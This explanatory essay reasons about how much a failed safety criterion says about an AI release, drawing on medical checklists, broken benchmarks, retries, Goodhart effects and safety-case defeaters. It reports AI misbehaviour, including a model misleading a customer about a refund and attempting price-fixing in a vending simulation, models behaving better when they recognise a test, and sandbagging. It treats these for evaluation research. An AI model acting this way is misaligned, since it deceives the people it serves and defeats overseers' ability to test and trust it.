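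The FDA rejects relaxing the tests because it would weaken the evidence for each outcome. Berger's analysis supports the FDA by showing that the buyer's risk is greatest when a product narrowly misses one standard and is excellent on all the others. A drug that works very well on one outcome and not at all on the other would pass the relaxed tests 15.8% of the time. Niehaus and colleagues acknowledge that their adjustment would not suit every case, but their caveat is about dependence between tests, and a drug that fails on one outcome is a problem even when the tests are independent.

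The gap is much larger with 20 tests. If each test wrongly passes a release 83% of the time, a release that lacks all 20 conditions gets through only 2.5% of the time, while one that lacks a single condition and easily meets the rest gets through 83% of the time. This case is realistic for AI, because a model can have good documentation and good safeguards against misuse but still tend to wreck customers' systems.

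The list of 20 criteria above has the same weakness. It stops 96% of unsafe releases only because the example assumes they are more likely than safe releases to fail each criterion. If an unsafe release had a 15% chance of failing one criterion and were no worse than a safe release on the other 19, it would pass the whole list 32% of the time, almost as often as a safe release does.

Berger's guarantee also covers only the standards on the list, and its strength depends on the accuracy of each test. In the earlier example, the agent tests missed 20% of the releases that lacked the condition they were checking for, so the guarantee limits wrong approvals of such releases to 20%. Adding a criterion about paperwork does not lower that limit or protect against a hazard that nobody listed, but it gives safe releases another way to fail.

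Better tests avoid the trade-off. Suppose that more test runs and clearer scoring cut each criterion's false alarm rate from 5% to 0.5%, while unsafe releases still fail each criterion 15% of the time. Then 90% of safe releases pass all 20 criteria, compared with 36% before. If a release fails at least one criterion, the chance that it is unsafe is now 53%, up from 14%.

### Five criteria for neck injuries

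Doctors use checklists of this kind, and medical researchers have measured how often patients with and without a disease fail them. One of the largest studies, known as NEXUS, concerned people who arrived at American emergency departments after a blow or a fall. Doctors were X-raying nearly all of them for fear of missing a broken neck. *Validity of a set of clinical criteria to rule out injury* (2000) reports a test of five criteria for deciding who could go without an X-ray:

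- no tenderness along the middle of the neck
- no sign of nerve damage
- normal alertness
- no intoxication
- no other injury painful enough to distract the patient from a neck injury.

A patient had to meet all five to count as low-risk. The researchers applied the criteria to 34,069 patients at 21 hospitals, all of whom had X-rays anyway. The published figures give these counts:

| | Neck injury | No neck injury | Total |
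|---|---|---|---|
| Failed at least one criterion | 810 | 28,950 | 29,760 |
| Met all five | 8 | 4,301 | 4,309 |
| All patients | 818 | 33,251 | 34,069 |

The list flagged 99.0% of injured patients (its sensitivity). Only 12.9% of uninjured patients met all five criteria (its specificity), so the false alarm rate was 87.1%. The likelihood ratio of failing at least one criterion was therefore 99.0%/87.1%, or about 1.14. Such a failure raised the chance of injury from 2.4% to 2.7%, while meeting all five lowered it to 0.2%.

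The test was meant to find people who could safely skip an X-ray. It found more than 4,000 of them and missed eight injuries, only two of which the researchers classed as clinically significant. The test looks terrible if judged by failed results alone, because failing it gave a patient little reason to think their neck was broken and only removed the reason for skipping the X-ray.

In *Test performance of the individual nexus low-risk clinical screening criteria*, Panacek, Mower and colleagues (2001) used the same data and concluded that the list needed all five criteria, despite its many false alarms. Of the 818 injured patients, 236 (29%) had failed exactly one criterion, and for each criterion, at least eight injured patients had failed only that one. Dropping any criterion would have at least doubled the number of missed injuries, from 8 to 16 or more, which Panacek and colleagues concluded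 doctors could not accept.

So a criterion can be indispensable to a list even when failing it is weak evidence. This supports the conjunctive rule where missing a danger would be very harmful. It does not make each failure more alarming, because most of the people who failed were uninjured. The 236 patients alone also don't show how much a single failure counts, since that depends on how many uninjured patients failed exactly one criterion too.

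### The same list with other patients

How much a failure counted also depended on the patients. *Implementation of National Emergency X-Radiography Utilization Study (NEXUS) Criteria in Pediatrics* reviews studies of the five criteria in children. In one study, the criteria caught every injury and cleared 20% of uninjured children, so a failure had a likelihood ratio of about 1.25. In another, a retrospective study of children aged ten or younger, they caught only 43% of injuries and cleared 96% of uninjured children. A failure there had a likelihood ratio of about 11, but a pass was no longer a safe reason to skip an X-ray.

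*Prospective Validation of Modified NEXUS Cervical Spine Injury Criteria* reports a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 47.7% for an adapted version of the NEXUS criteria in elderly people who had fallen. These figures give a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. However, the study found only 11 injuries, and the margin of error for sensitivity extended down to 68%.

The list's performance also depends on who applies it. *Evaluation of the safety of C-spine clearance by paramedics* reports that clinicians in Canada found they could not judge intoxication and distracting injuries consistently. When researchers there applied the criteria to an existing database, the list missed 10 of 148 important injuries, a sensitivity of 93%. That analysis was retrospective, so it may understate how well the criteria work at the bedside, but it shows that the list's sensitivity is not fixed at the original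 99%.

An AI developer should expect similar variation. Failure rates from tests on chatbots may not hold for agents, and two evaluators may disagree about whether an unauthorised action was "serious". A developer that uses another company's checklist cannot assume it will have the same false alarm rate.

### Red flags for back pain

Lists of warning signs for back pain are much longer. These signs, called red flags, are supposed to identify the few patients whose pain comes from a fracture, cancer or another serious disease. *Prevalence of and screening for serious spinal pathology in patients* (2009) covered 1,172 people who saw a clinician in Sydney about new back pain. The clinicians asked 25 red-flag questions, and the researchers tracked the patients for a year to find out who was seriously ill.

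Only 11 patients (0.9%) had a serious disease, and eight of these had fractures. But 80.4% of all patients had at least one red flag, and the typical patient had two. Even if all 11 had a flag, having at least one would have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.25, and would raise a patient's chance of serious disease from 0.9% to 1.2%.

With 25 questions on the list, 80% of patients can have at least one flag even if no single question raises flags often. If the flags were independent and equally common, each would need to appear in only about 6% of patients to produce that result.

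Some flags were also much more informative than others. Only three of the flags that guidelines recommended for detecting fractures were informative: long-term use of corticosteroids, age over 70 and significant trauma. A doctor who treated every flag as equally serious would give these three too little weight.

The clinicians did better when they made an overall judgement after asking the questions. They diagnosed serious disease in 11 patients and were right about five. These counts imply a likelihood ratio of nearly 90 for a diagnosis, compared with at most 1.25 for the presence of any flag. But the clinicians missed six of the 11 patients who actually had serious disease, so their judgement was a poor way to rule it out. All of these figures are rough because there were so few cases.

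### From patients to AI releases

As with patients, the more criteria an AI release is checked against, the more likely a safe one is to fail at least one of them. A regulator that requires 25 criteria should expect most safe releases to fail at least one, unless the false alarm rates are very low, and should decide in advance how to handle the failures. The specific numbers from the patients do not carry over to AI, because serious disease was rare among them and unsafe releases may not be rare.

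Doctors also follow up a failed NEXUS list with an X-ray, which is quick and fairly conclusive, so a false alarm does little harm. For some AI hazards, no second test would settle the question. The developer has to act on weak evidence, and a false alarm can lead to months of delay or unnecessary safeguards.

Patients also have no reason to practise for the examination, whereas a developer can retrain a model until it passes a criterion. Retraining may improve the model's behaviour on the test more than its behaviour in use. Unsafe releases would then pass almost as often as safe ones, and the 19 passes that made a single failure look minor would be much weaker evidence of safety.

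## Why a criterion failed and what that says about the rest

If the missing pages of Marlow's documentation only record the project's history, their absence doesn't affect what Marlow does. It can still be evidence about Marlow's safety, because the same carelessness that left the documentation incomplete may also have led the developers to neglect their safety work.

Suppose that the safety work is poor in 20% of releases, and that its quality affects both the documents and the risk:

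| Safety work | Share of releases | Documents incomplete | Release unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Good | 80% | 10% | 5% |

Assume too that among releases with equally good safety work, unsafe ones are no more likely than safe ones to have incomplete documents. (These figures replace the earlier failure rates for documentation.)

Of 1,000 releases, 100 have poor safety work and incomplete documents, and 30 of these are unsafe. Another 80 have good safety work and incomplete documents, and 4 of these are unsafe. So 34 of the 180 releases with incomplete documents are unsafe, or about 19%, compared with 10% of all releases. The failure has a likelihood ratio of about 2.1, even though completing the documents would not make any release safer.

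### Screening off

Now suppose an auditor examines Marlow's safety work. The chance that the release is unsafe is then 5% if the auditor finds the work good and 30% if the auditor finds it poor, whatever the state of the documents. The documents were only a clue to the quality of the work, which the audit has established directly.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach called this relation "screening off". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020), C screens off A from B if

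P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C).

Here C is good safety work, A is incomplete documents and B is an unsafe release. Of the 800 releases with good work, 4 (10% × 5%) both have incomplete documents and are unsafe. In the encyclopedia's example, a fall in atmospheric pressure causes both a drop in a barometer and a storm. Once people know that the pressure has fallen, a broken barometer that hasn't moved gives them no reason to expect better weather.

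A developer that fails on documentation and then hurriedly writes the missing pages has met the criterion without reducing the risk, just as pushing the mercury in a barometer back up would not prevent a storm. Evidence that the safety work was good would be a better answer to the regulator.

Real audits make mistakes, so an audit's result only partly replaces the evidence from the documents. If an auditor approves 90% of good work but also 20% of poor work, an approved release has about a 10% chance of being unsafe if its documents are incomplete and a 6% chance if they are complete.

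People sometimes choose a criterion only because it is a sign of something else. The rock band Van Halen had a contract that banned brown M&M's backstage. Its singer, David Lee Roth, later said that a brown sweet showed the venue had not read the contract, so the crew would recheck the whole production, including the electrics. Doug Mack doubts this story in Smithsonian magazine's *Why Did Van Halen Demand Concert Venues Remove Brown M&M’s* and thinks the clause was marketing. He cites the objection that the person who makes the sandwiches is not the electrician. A brown sweet is evidence about the wiring only if the two have something in common, such as a careless manager. The documentation criterion depends on a similar link between the people who write Marlow's documents and the people who test it.

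### Two failures with one cause

Suppose Marlow's developer has also failed to keep a proper log of its tests, and that this failure is as common as incomplete documentation, occurring in 50% of releases with poor safety work and 10% of the others. Both failures are signs of poor safety work, so the first already makes the second more likely. Multiplying the odds by 2.1 twice would be wrong because it would treat the two criteria as independent.

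The following table shows the chance that a release is unsafe after several failures of this kind:

| Failures with the same cause | Correct chance unsafe | Chance if wrongly treated as independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 19% |
| 2 | 27% | 33% |
| 3 | 29% | 51% |
| 5 | 30% | 82% |

The correct probability that the release is unsafe can never exceed 30%, because that is the probability when the safety work is certainly poor. After three failures the regulator is already 97% sure that the work is poor, so a fourth or fifth failure can barely raise the probability. A critic who treated five such failures as independent would conclude that the release is probably unsafe when it is probably safe.

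Reichenbach illustrated the same point with a theatre troupe whose two leading actors eat together. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, each actor is ill on 17% of nights. If their illnesses were independent, both would be ill on 2.9% of nights, but because they sometimes share tainted food, both are ill on 7.3%. When both are ill, there is an 88% chance that the food was tainted, so the manager should look for a shared cause before two separate ones.

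In the extreme case, one event always produces both failures. If the developer loses the file with the results of the attack on Marlow's safeguards, Marlow may fail the safeguards criterion for lack of evidence and the documentation criterion because a section is empty. The regulator then learns nothing more from the second failure. To find such overlaps, a regulator can ask whether it would have expected each failure after learning of the others.

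### Four results that look alike

The cause of a failure can also lie in the test. A checklist may record "not passed" when the system really failed, when the result was inconclusive, when the test was broken, or when nobody ran it. These results deserve very different weights:

| What happened | Likelihood ratio | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|
| Valid failure: the test worked and the system failed it | The full ratio for that test | Find the cause, then fix it or add protections |
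| Inconclusive: the test ran but could not answer the question | Close to 1 | Get better evidence, or take precautions in the meantime |
| Broken test: the system would have failed whatever it did | 1, once someone has found the fault | Repair the test and run it again |
| Test never run | Depends on why | Ask for the reason, and run the test if it still matters |

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, provides an example of a valid failure. When the testing company Andon Labs had it run a simulated vending-machine business, the model told a customer that a refund was coming, then considered not sending it because "every dollar counts". It also tried to fix prices with other players. Its instructions were to do what it takes to maximise profits, and Anthropic is not certain how much this wording contributed. The result is therefore strong evidence of how the model behaves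 under such instructions, but weaker evidence of how it behaves without them.

Another test of the same model was inconclusive. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar behaviour, found no egregious misalignment in early versions, but the model said so often that it was being tested that Apollo gave no formal assessment. Apollo's summary in Anthropic's system card says that its testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment. The model would have failed a checklist that required a clean report from Apollo, but by Apollo's account that failure should not have changed the estimated chance that the release was unsafe.

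A developer may still respond cautiously to an inconclusive result, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex. Anthropic found it hard to say with full confidence whether Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, had reached CB-1, so it applied the protections for models that have. Such a precaution is not further evidence that the model is dangerous.

### Broken tests

Recent audits have found many broken tests. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, re-examined 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks for agents that operate websites and desktop software. Two AI models reviewed every record, and two groups of people independently checked 104 of them, including every case where the AI models disagreed. The final verdicts were:

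- 122 genuine failures by the agent
- 16 successes that the automatic checker had wrongly rejected
- 7 broken tasks
- 5 cases with too little evidence to tell.

Of the 150 failures, 23 (15.3%) were wrongly scored as failures. One task asked for the battery level of a virtual computer that had no battery data. In another, the agent correctly listed the book recommendations it was asked for and still failed. The error rate varied between benchmarks, from none of 24 failures on one to more than a fifth on two others, though these samples are small.

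An evaluator who suspects a faulty test needs a way to tell a fault in the test from a failure by the agent. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) treats a task as faulty if the agent could not have found out what the test required, or if the test rejects a solution that does what the instructions describe. This rule applies even if the agent also made mistakes, so showing that a test was faulty invalidates the failed result but doesn't show that the system would have passed a sound test.

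Test faults weaken the evidence from a failure most when safe systems almost never fail the test. The rare alarm described earlier goes off for 1% of unsafe releases and 0.01% of safe ones, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 100. If a fault also sets it off in one test in 1,000, whether or not the system is safe, the ratio falls to about 10, and the chance that a release is unsafe after an alarm falls from 92% to 53%. Checking the logs is well worth doing, because ruling out a fault restores the ratio to 100.

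Broken tests can also make a system look safer than it is. A model passes a test for a dangerous capability by doing badly, so a broken task would hide the capability. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that changes to websites had broken 13 of the 46 browser tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, and had made agents look 28% less capable on them. In the airline part of another benchmark, τ-bench, 38% of the tasks were deliberately unsolvable, and an agent that did nothing passed them.

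According to *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), checking a benchmark once is not enough, because tests can still reject correct solutions after a review. Developers should also check passes as carefully as failures, because investigating only the failures will remove errors that make Marlow look dangerous and leave those that make it look safe.

### Tests that nobody ran

A missing result can count for or against safety, depending on why it is missing. Anthropic writes that it may leave out laborious studies for models that do not advance the frontier of capability, because these studies are unlikely to change its assessment. One example is uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. If developers follow this policy accurately, missing trials will be more common among weak, safe models. Suppose that 40% of safe releases and 20% of unsafe ones lack such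 a trial. Its absence then has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 and lowers a 10% chance that a release is unsafe to about 5%.

The same missing trial would be a bad sign if developers left out trials because they were rushed or expected bad results. If 10% of safe releases and 30% of unsafe ones lacked a trial for such reasons, its absence would raise the chance that a release is unsafe from 10% to 25%. A regulator that knows only that the trial is missing cannot tell why. A reason the developer recorded before testing began is more convincing than one it offers afterwards.

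### Several attempts at the same test

Developers usually want their models to pass, so they may repeat a test after a failure. Suppose that 30% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones fail a test, and that a developer can run it up to three times and needs only one pass. If the attempts are independent, 2.7% of unsafe models (0.3³) and 0.1% of safe ones (0.1³) fail all three. Failing all three therefore has a likelihood ratio of 27, compared with 3 for failing a single attempt.

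A pass becomes almost worthless. With one attempt, it lowers the chance that the release is unsafe from 10% to 8%. With three, 97.3% of unsafe models pass eventually, and a pass lowers the chance only to 9.8%. The developer can recover much of the lost information by reporting every attempt:

| Result | Unsafe models | Safe models | Likelihood ratio | Chance unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed at the first attempt | 70% | 90% | 0.78 | 8% |
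| Passed at the second | 21% | 9% | 2.3 | 21% |
| Passed at the third | 6.3% | 0.9% | 7 | 44% |
| Failed all three | 2.7% | 0.1% | 27 | 75% |

A model that passes on the third attempt is more than four times as likely to be unsafe as an untested one, but the checklist would record it as a pass. A regulator that allows repeated attempts should therefore ask how many there were.

These figures assume that the attempts are independent. If the same flaw makes Marlow fail every time, the second and third failures add no evidence, and the likelihood ratio stays at 3. A pass also keeps its full value as evidence in that case, because a model that fails once will fail every retry. Most real tests probably fall between these two cases, since a model's behavior varies from run to run but also has consistent patterns.

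### Training to the test

Developers often change a model between attempts at a test. If the change removes the flaw that caused the failure, the earlier result no longer describes the model, and the new pass deserves normal weight. If the change only helps the model with the test, the pass is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people aim for it.

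Van Halen's clause banning brown sweets had the same weakness. By 1980 the press had made it famous, and venues took care to remove the brown sweets and joked about the clause in interviews. A bowl without brown sweets no longer showed that anyone had read the rest of the contract.

Models can also pass without any deliberate effort by the developer. Test questions may end up in the training data, and Dong and colleagues note that agents with web access can sometimes look up a benchmark's answers during the test. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 separately claims that such contamination and Goodhart's law posed little significant risk. The report is right to state this explicitly, because good results on alignment tests mean little unless it is true.

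The best protection is a set of test questions that the developer never uses to train the model or to choose between versions of it. If Marlow does well on the old questions and badly on fresh ones of equal difficulty, it has probably learned the test. The fresh questions become less useful each time the developer uses them to guide further training, so the developer will need new ones from time to time.

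### Models that recognise a test

A model can also undermine a test by recognising it, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behaving differently. Reading a model's answers is a poor way to detect this awareness. AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for two earlier Claude models. But when AISI asked Opus 4.6 to judge single interactions, it recognised evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 15% or less for the earlier models, according to Anthropic's system card.

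*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found a similar gap in six models with public weights. In all six, the model's internal activity predicted better than chance whether a prompt was a test or an ordinary conversation, yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs showed no sign of awareness. The test prompts and the conversations also differed in subject and style, so the internal signal may partly reflect those differences.

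Recognition matters for safety only if it changes behaviour. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, gave 55 harmful requests to the model Qwen3-32B, 500 times each, and sorted the runs by what the model wrote in its reasoning:

| What the model wrote about being tested | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.7% |
| The user is testing its abilities | 42.6% |
| The user is testing its safety | 79.8% |

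The model was much more cautious when it thought someone was testing its safety. Some of the gap may come from the requests, since more blatant ones are easier to refuse and to recognise as tests. When each request counts equally, the first and last figures move closer together, to 38.8% and 73.6%. Zhuang and Aranguri also chose the requests that produced the most awareness of being tested, so the effect on an ordinary safety test could be smaller.

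Experiments that change a model's internal activity give more direct evidence of cause and effect. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research describes how Anthropic suppressed features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then less often mentioned being tested and misbehaved more. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. It also cites work suggesting that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. The effect seems real in some models, but its size may vary between models.

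The effect on Marlow's results depends on which models change their behaviour. The next table starts with a test that 30% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones fail when they do not recognise it. Models that hide then behave well in tests where they would otherwise have failed:

| Who hides bad behaviour | Unsafe models that fail | Safe models that fail | Chance unsafe after a failure | Chance unsafe after a pass |
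|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 30% | 10% | 25% | 8% |
| All models, half the time | 15% | 5% | 25% | 9% |
| Only unsafe models, half the time | 15% | 10% | 14% | 9.5% |
| Only unsafe models, 80% of the time | 6% | 10% | 6% | 10.4% |

A pass is less reassuring whenever models hide. A failure is equally strong evidence of danger if safe and unsafe models hide equally often, but weaker evidence if only unsafe ones hide, because a larger share of the remaining failures are false alarms. In the last row, a pass is very slight evidence of danger, so the test is misleading.

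A failure can also be less worrying if the model misbehaved because it thought the test was a game. Zhuang and Aranguri's figures show no sign of this, since the model refused more often even when it thought the user was testing its abilities. But their requests were all of one kind, and an agent in an obviously artificial business simulation might respond differently. So after a failure, evaluators should check whether the model seemed to believe the scenario was real.

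A model that recognizes a capability test could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It would then pass Marlow's second criterion by scoring below the line. Anthropic found no sandbagging when it monitored Claude Opus 5's use inside the company, but monitoring can miss a model that sandbags well.

Evaluators can make passes more trustworthy in several ways. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that a model's awareness of being tested depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that outside testers need to see inside a model, because this awareness increasingly affects tests that only observe behaviour.

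Developers can also test a model on real work. Anthropic took 9,000 past requests that its staff had made to its coding assistant, reran them with Claude Opus 4.6 and flagged no sabotage. Such requests contain fewer signs of a test, so the result is harder to attribute to the model recognizing that it was being tested. The result still can't rule out that the model sabotages work extremely rarely, or only when it is confident that nobody will catch it. AISI named both as limitations of its own sabotage tests.

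## What a failed premise does to a safety case

If Marlow's agent tests turn out to be faulty, a checklist shows only that one criterion is no longer met. A safety case also shows which conclusions depended on those tests, because it links each piece of evidence to the claims it supports.

A safety case has three kinds of parts, which Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) describe in a set of templates for autonomous systems. Claims are statements about the system, such as "Marlow will not take serious unauthorised actions". Evidence is factual material, such as test results. Arguments are the reasons why the evidence, or a group of smaller claims, supports a claim. The top claim, that the release is safe enough, is usually too vague to test directly, so developers divide it into smaller claims, and divide those again, until they reach claims they can support with evidence.

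Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, expand an AISI template for arguing that a model is too weak to do serious harm through cyberattacks. The top claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. It has two sub-claims: the model would not help attackers with conventional attacks, and it poses no risk of novel ones. Nobody can test a model for kinds of attack that nobody has thought of, so the second sub-claim depends partly on a fast response. The developer claims that it can detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days, because:

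- monitoring detects every novel attack within one day
- the developer updates the safety case within five days of detecting an attack
- the developer takes the model offline within one day of the top claim becoming false.

These details are hypothetical. Barrett and colleagues also add a side claim, an extra premise that makes the step valid. In this example, the side claim is that the three stages follow one another without delay. If all four premises are true, the response takes at most 1 + 5 + 1 = 7 days.

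They apply Assurance 2.0, a stricter way of building and checking safety cases. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) want every step of this kind to be deductive, so that true premises guarantee the conclusion. For example, a developer who argues that Marlow is safe because each hazard on a list has been dealt with needs a side claim that the list is complete. If the developer has no evidence for this yet, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest keeping a placeholder claim in the case as a reminder that something is missing.

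The original AISI template gave evidence for its claim about novel attacks but no argument connecting the two. Feakins and colleagues criticise this because a safety case is supposed to explain why the evidence supports the claim. Without that explanation, a reviewer has no reasoning to challenge.

Even in a deductive step, a false premise does not necessarily make the conclusion false. Suppose monitoring takes two days to detect an attack, but the developer updates the safety case in three days and shuts the model down in one. The first sub-claim is false, but the conclusion is still true because the whole response takes only six days. The premises together were enough to guarantee the conclusion, but it could be true without the first one. If monitoring took eight days, the conclusion would be false as well.

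### Attacks on the claim, the evidence and the inference

A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of a safety case. Barrett and colleagues distinguish three types. Suppose the developer of Marlow claims that Marlow's safeguards can withstand determined attackers, citing as evidence that experts tried to break them for two weeks and failed.

| Type of defeater | What it attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
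| Rebutting | The claim | A user has published a jailbreak that works |
| Undermining | The evidence | The file with the experts' results is corrupt |
| Undercutting | The inference from evidence to claim | The experts attacked an older version of Marlow |

The corrupt file and the older version only remove a reason to believe that the safeguards are strong, whereas the published jailbreak is a reason to believe that they are weak. This is the distinction made earlier between retracting a premise and learning that it is false.

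Bloomfield and Rushby use only two types in their 2020 paper, and count weak evidence as a form of undercutting. In their example, a tool judges test results, and engineers check the tool by running it on the previous version of a system. If the requirements have changed since then, the tool was equally likely to do well whether or not it can judge the new version. The evidence is accurate, but it has no weight because its likelihood ratio is 1.

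A defeater can rebut a sub-claim without rebutting the top claim. Even with a working jailbreak, the release may be safe if Marlow lacks the dangerous capability. To show that the release is unsafe, a critic needs an argument for that conclusion, which Bloomfield and Rushby call a countercase. They point out that a single strong defeater may be enough for one, which is true if the defeater shows that a necessary condition has failed.

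Developers want their safety case to succeed, so they are not the best people to find defeaters. Barrett and colleagues recommend that the team challenge the case first, then colleagues who did not work on it, and then outsiders. They compare this to a trial, in which two biased lawyers can help a court reach an accurate verdict. Outsiders reviewing a missile defence system found a risk of accidental launch, which a participant credited partly to the reviewers not being strongly biased towards confirming that the system was safe.

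### "Unsupported" and "false"

In Assurance 2.0, as Barrett and colleagues describe it, the effect of a defeater that investigators confirm, or "sustain", depends on whether it is exploratory or exact. An exploratory defeater raises a doubt about part of the case, and sustaining it makes that part "unsupported". An exact defeater contradicts the part it attacks, so sustaining it makes that part "false". If investigators refute a defeater, it no longer counts. If they can't settle the matter, the part stays unsupported.

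Any claim that depends on an unsupported claim then becomes unsupported too. If the claim about detecting attacks within a day is unsupported, so is the claim about the seven-day response, then the claim about novel attacks, and finally the top claim. One open doubt near the bottom is enough to leave the top claim unsupported, however good the rest of the case is.

If a sub-claim is false, the claim above it is unsupported but not necessarily false, because the argument showed only that the sub-claims were sufficient for it. Inferring that the release is unsafe because the top claim is unsupported is therefore the fallacy of denying the antecedent.

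The rule is strict but sound as a rule about what the developer has shown. Its weakness is that it doesn't distinguish between very different problems. A missing page and a broken safeguard can both leave the top claim unsupported, so a decision-maker also needs to know which part failed and whether that part was unsupported or false.

Once a defeater is sustained, the developer has to change the system or the argument. One defeater in the cyberattack case is evidence that managers under pressure to keep a model online do not follow the shutdown procedure. Barrett and colleagues suggest the developer could respond by giving an independent body authority over shutdowns.

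### Accepting a known gap

No developer can remove every doubt about a complex system, so Assurance 2.0 allows residual doubts, which are minor doubts that the developer has examined and accepted. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a case good enough when people have dealt with every doubt they identified and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Marlow's developer could, for instance, narrow its claim to the documents that affect safe use and accept the missing pages on the project's history as a residual doubt.

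Residual doubts can concern the logic of the argument, the evidence, or a valid step that does not fit how people will use the system. Barrett and colleagues propose adding doubts about circumstances outside the developer's control. For each doubt, someone has to judge how severe the harm could be and how likely it is.

Suppose the monitoring in the cyberattack case finds every novel attack but sometimes takes longer than a day. Under Assurance 2.0, the developer can set the delay aside when weighing the evidence that monitoring works, and decide separately whether to accept the risk from the delay. But the harm from a kind of attack that nobody has seen is hard to estimate. Barrett and colleagues expect the same problem with other AI risks, and suggest more emphasis on resilience, the ability to cope with harm that nobody predicted.

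A developer could abuse this route by calling a serious failure minor. According to Barrett and colleagues, if a doubt is significant and the developer can't remove or reduce it, the case has failed. The judgement that a doubt is minor therefore needs as much scrutiny as the evidence it replaces.

### Two ways to calculate confidence

Barrett and colleagues also tried to express confidence in the seven-day response as a probability. They made up a value for each of the seven parts of the argument:

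| Part of the argument | Confidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that monitoring detects attacks within a day | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Side claim for that evidence | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Evidence that the developer updates the case within five days | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Side claim for that evidence | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Evidence that the developer shuts the model down within a day | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Side claim for that evidence | 0.7 | 0.3 |
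| Side claim that the stages follow without delay | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The sum-of-doubts method subtracts the sum of the doubts from 1. The doubts here add up to 1.5, which gives −0.5. A probability cannot be negative, so the method gives a confidence of 0.

The product method multiplies the confidences:

0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.17,

or about 0.2. Without the four side claims, the two methods would have given 0.3 and 0.43.

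Barrett and colleagues then asked how confident the developer would have to be in each part to reach 95% overall. If all seven parts have the same confidence p, the two methods require

7p − 6 = 0.95 and p⁷ = 0.95.

Both give a p of about 99.3%. Barrett and colleagues doubt that a developer could be this sure of claims about future events, such as whether managers would shut a model down. The full case has many more parts, each of which would need even higher confidence.

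### What the calculations leave out

Barrett and colleagues write that the sum of doubts is exact when the doubts are independent. In fact it is exact when the doubts exclude one another, meaning that no two premises can fail together. Take an argument with two premises that each have a 10% chance of failing:

| How the failures are related | Chance that both premises hold |
|---|---|
| They never happen together | 80% |
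| They are independent | 81% |
| They always happen together | 90% |

The sum of doubts gives 80% in every case, which is never too high. The product gives 81%, which is right if the premises are independent and slightly too high if they can't fail together. Real premises often share causes of failure, as the earlier example of poor safety work showed. Barrett and colleagues note that the same budget and staff may support monitoring, updates and shutdowns. If so, the chance that all the premises hold could be well above the product.

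The second problem is larger. Both methods deal with the chance that every premise holds, and Barrett and colleagues treat this as the chance that the conclusion is true. That is correct only if the premises are necessary as well as sufficient. Otherwise the conclusion can also be true when a premise fails, as in the six-day response, and the full formula is

P(conclusion) = P(all premises hold) + P(a premise fails) × P(conclusion | a premise fails).

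The product method leaves out cases where a premise fails but the conclusion is still true. Suppose the developer would still respond within seven days in half of the cases where at least one premise fails. The chance of a response within seven days is then 0.17 + 0.83 × 0.5, or about 59%. If the premises are independent, the product of 17% is a lower bound on that chance.

The omission matters most when a premise has definitely failed. That premise's probability is then zero, so the product is zero too. But the probability that the conclusion is true is now P(conclusion | that premise fails), which might still be 50% or 90%. The argument no longer supports the conclusion that the system is safe, but the failure doesn't reduce the probability of safety to zero.

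Both methods also penalise thoroughness. A developer that divides a claim into ten independent parts and is 99% sure of each gets a product of 90%, while a less careful developer that declares itself 95% sure of the whole claim gets 95%. Bloomfield and Rushby allow people to correct the results for this by hand, but Barrett and colleagues point out that such adjustments are subjective and make cases harder to compare.

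Barrett and colleagues report that Bloomfield and Rushby advise using the numbers for comparisons, not as absolute values. In the cyberattack case, one doubt is that past attacks have gone undetected for weeks, and another is that managers may ignore the shutdown procedure. Barrett and colleagues estimate that refuting the first doubt would raise the product from 0.17 to 0.25, while refuting the second would raise it only to 0.20. If the two doubts are otherwise similar, the developer should therefore look into detection first. This advice still depends on guesses about how far each refutation would raise confidence.

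To make such guesses more repeatable, Barrett and colleagues had 50 copies of the language model GPT-4o-mini play different experts and revise their estimates over several rounds. The panel considered eight defeaters from the AISI template. It gave seven of them a 62% to 73% chance of being true and the eighth, that models scheme, a 19% chance. Repeated runs produced similar figures, but copies of one model can agree and all be wrong. On 100 general forecasting questions, however, the panel was better calibrated than human forecasters.

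If the eight defeaters were independent, these estimates would imply a 0.03% chance that none is true. This does not mean the release has a 99.97% chance of being unsafe, because the template is unfinished and Barrett and colleagues expect developers to resolve most of the defeaters with more work.

### Counting the doubts removed

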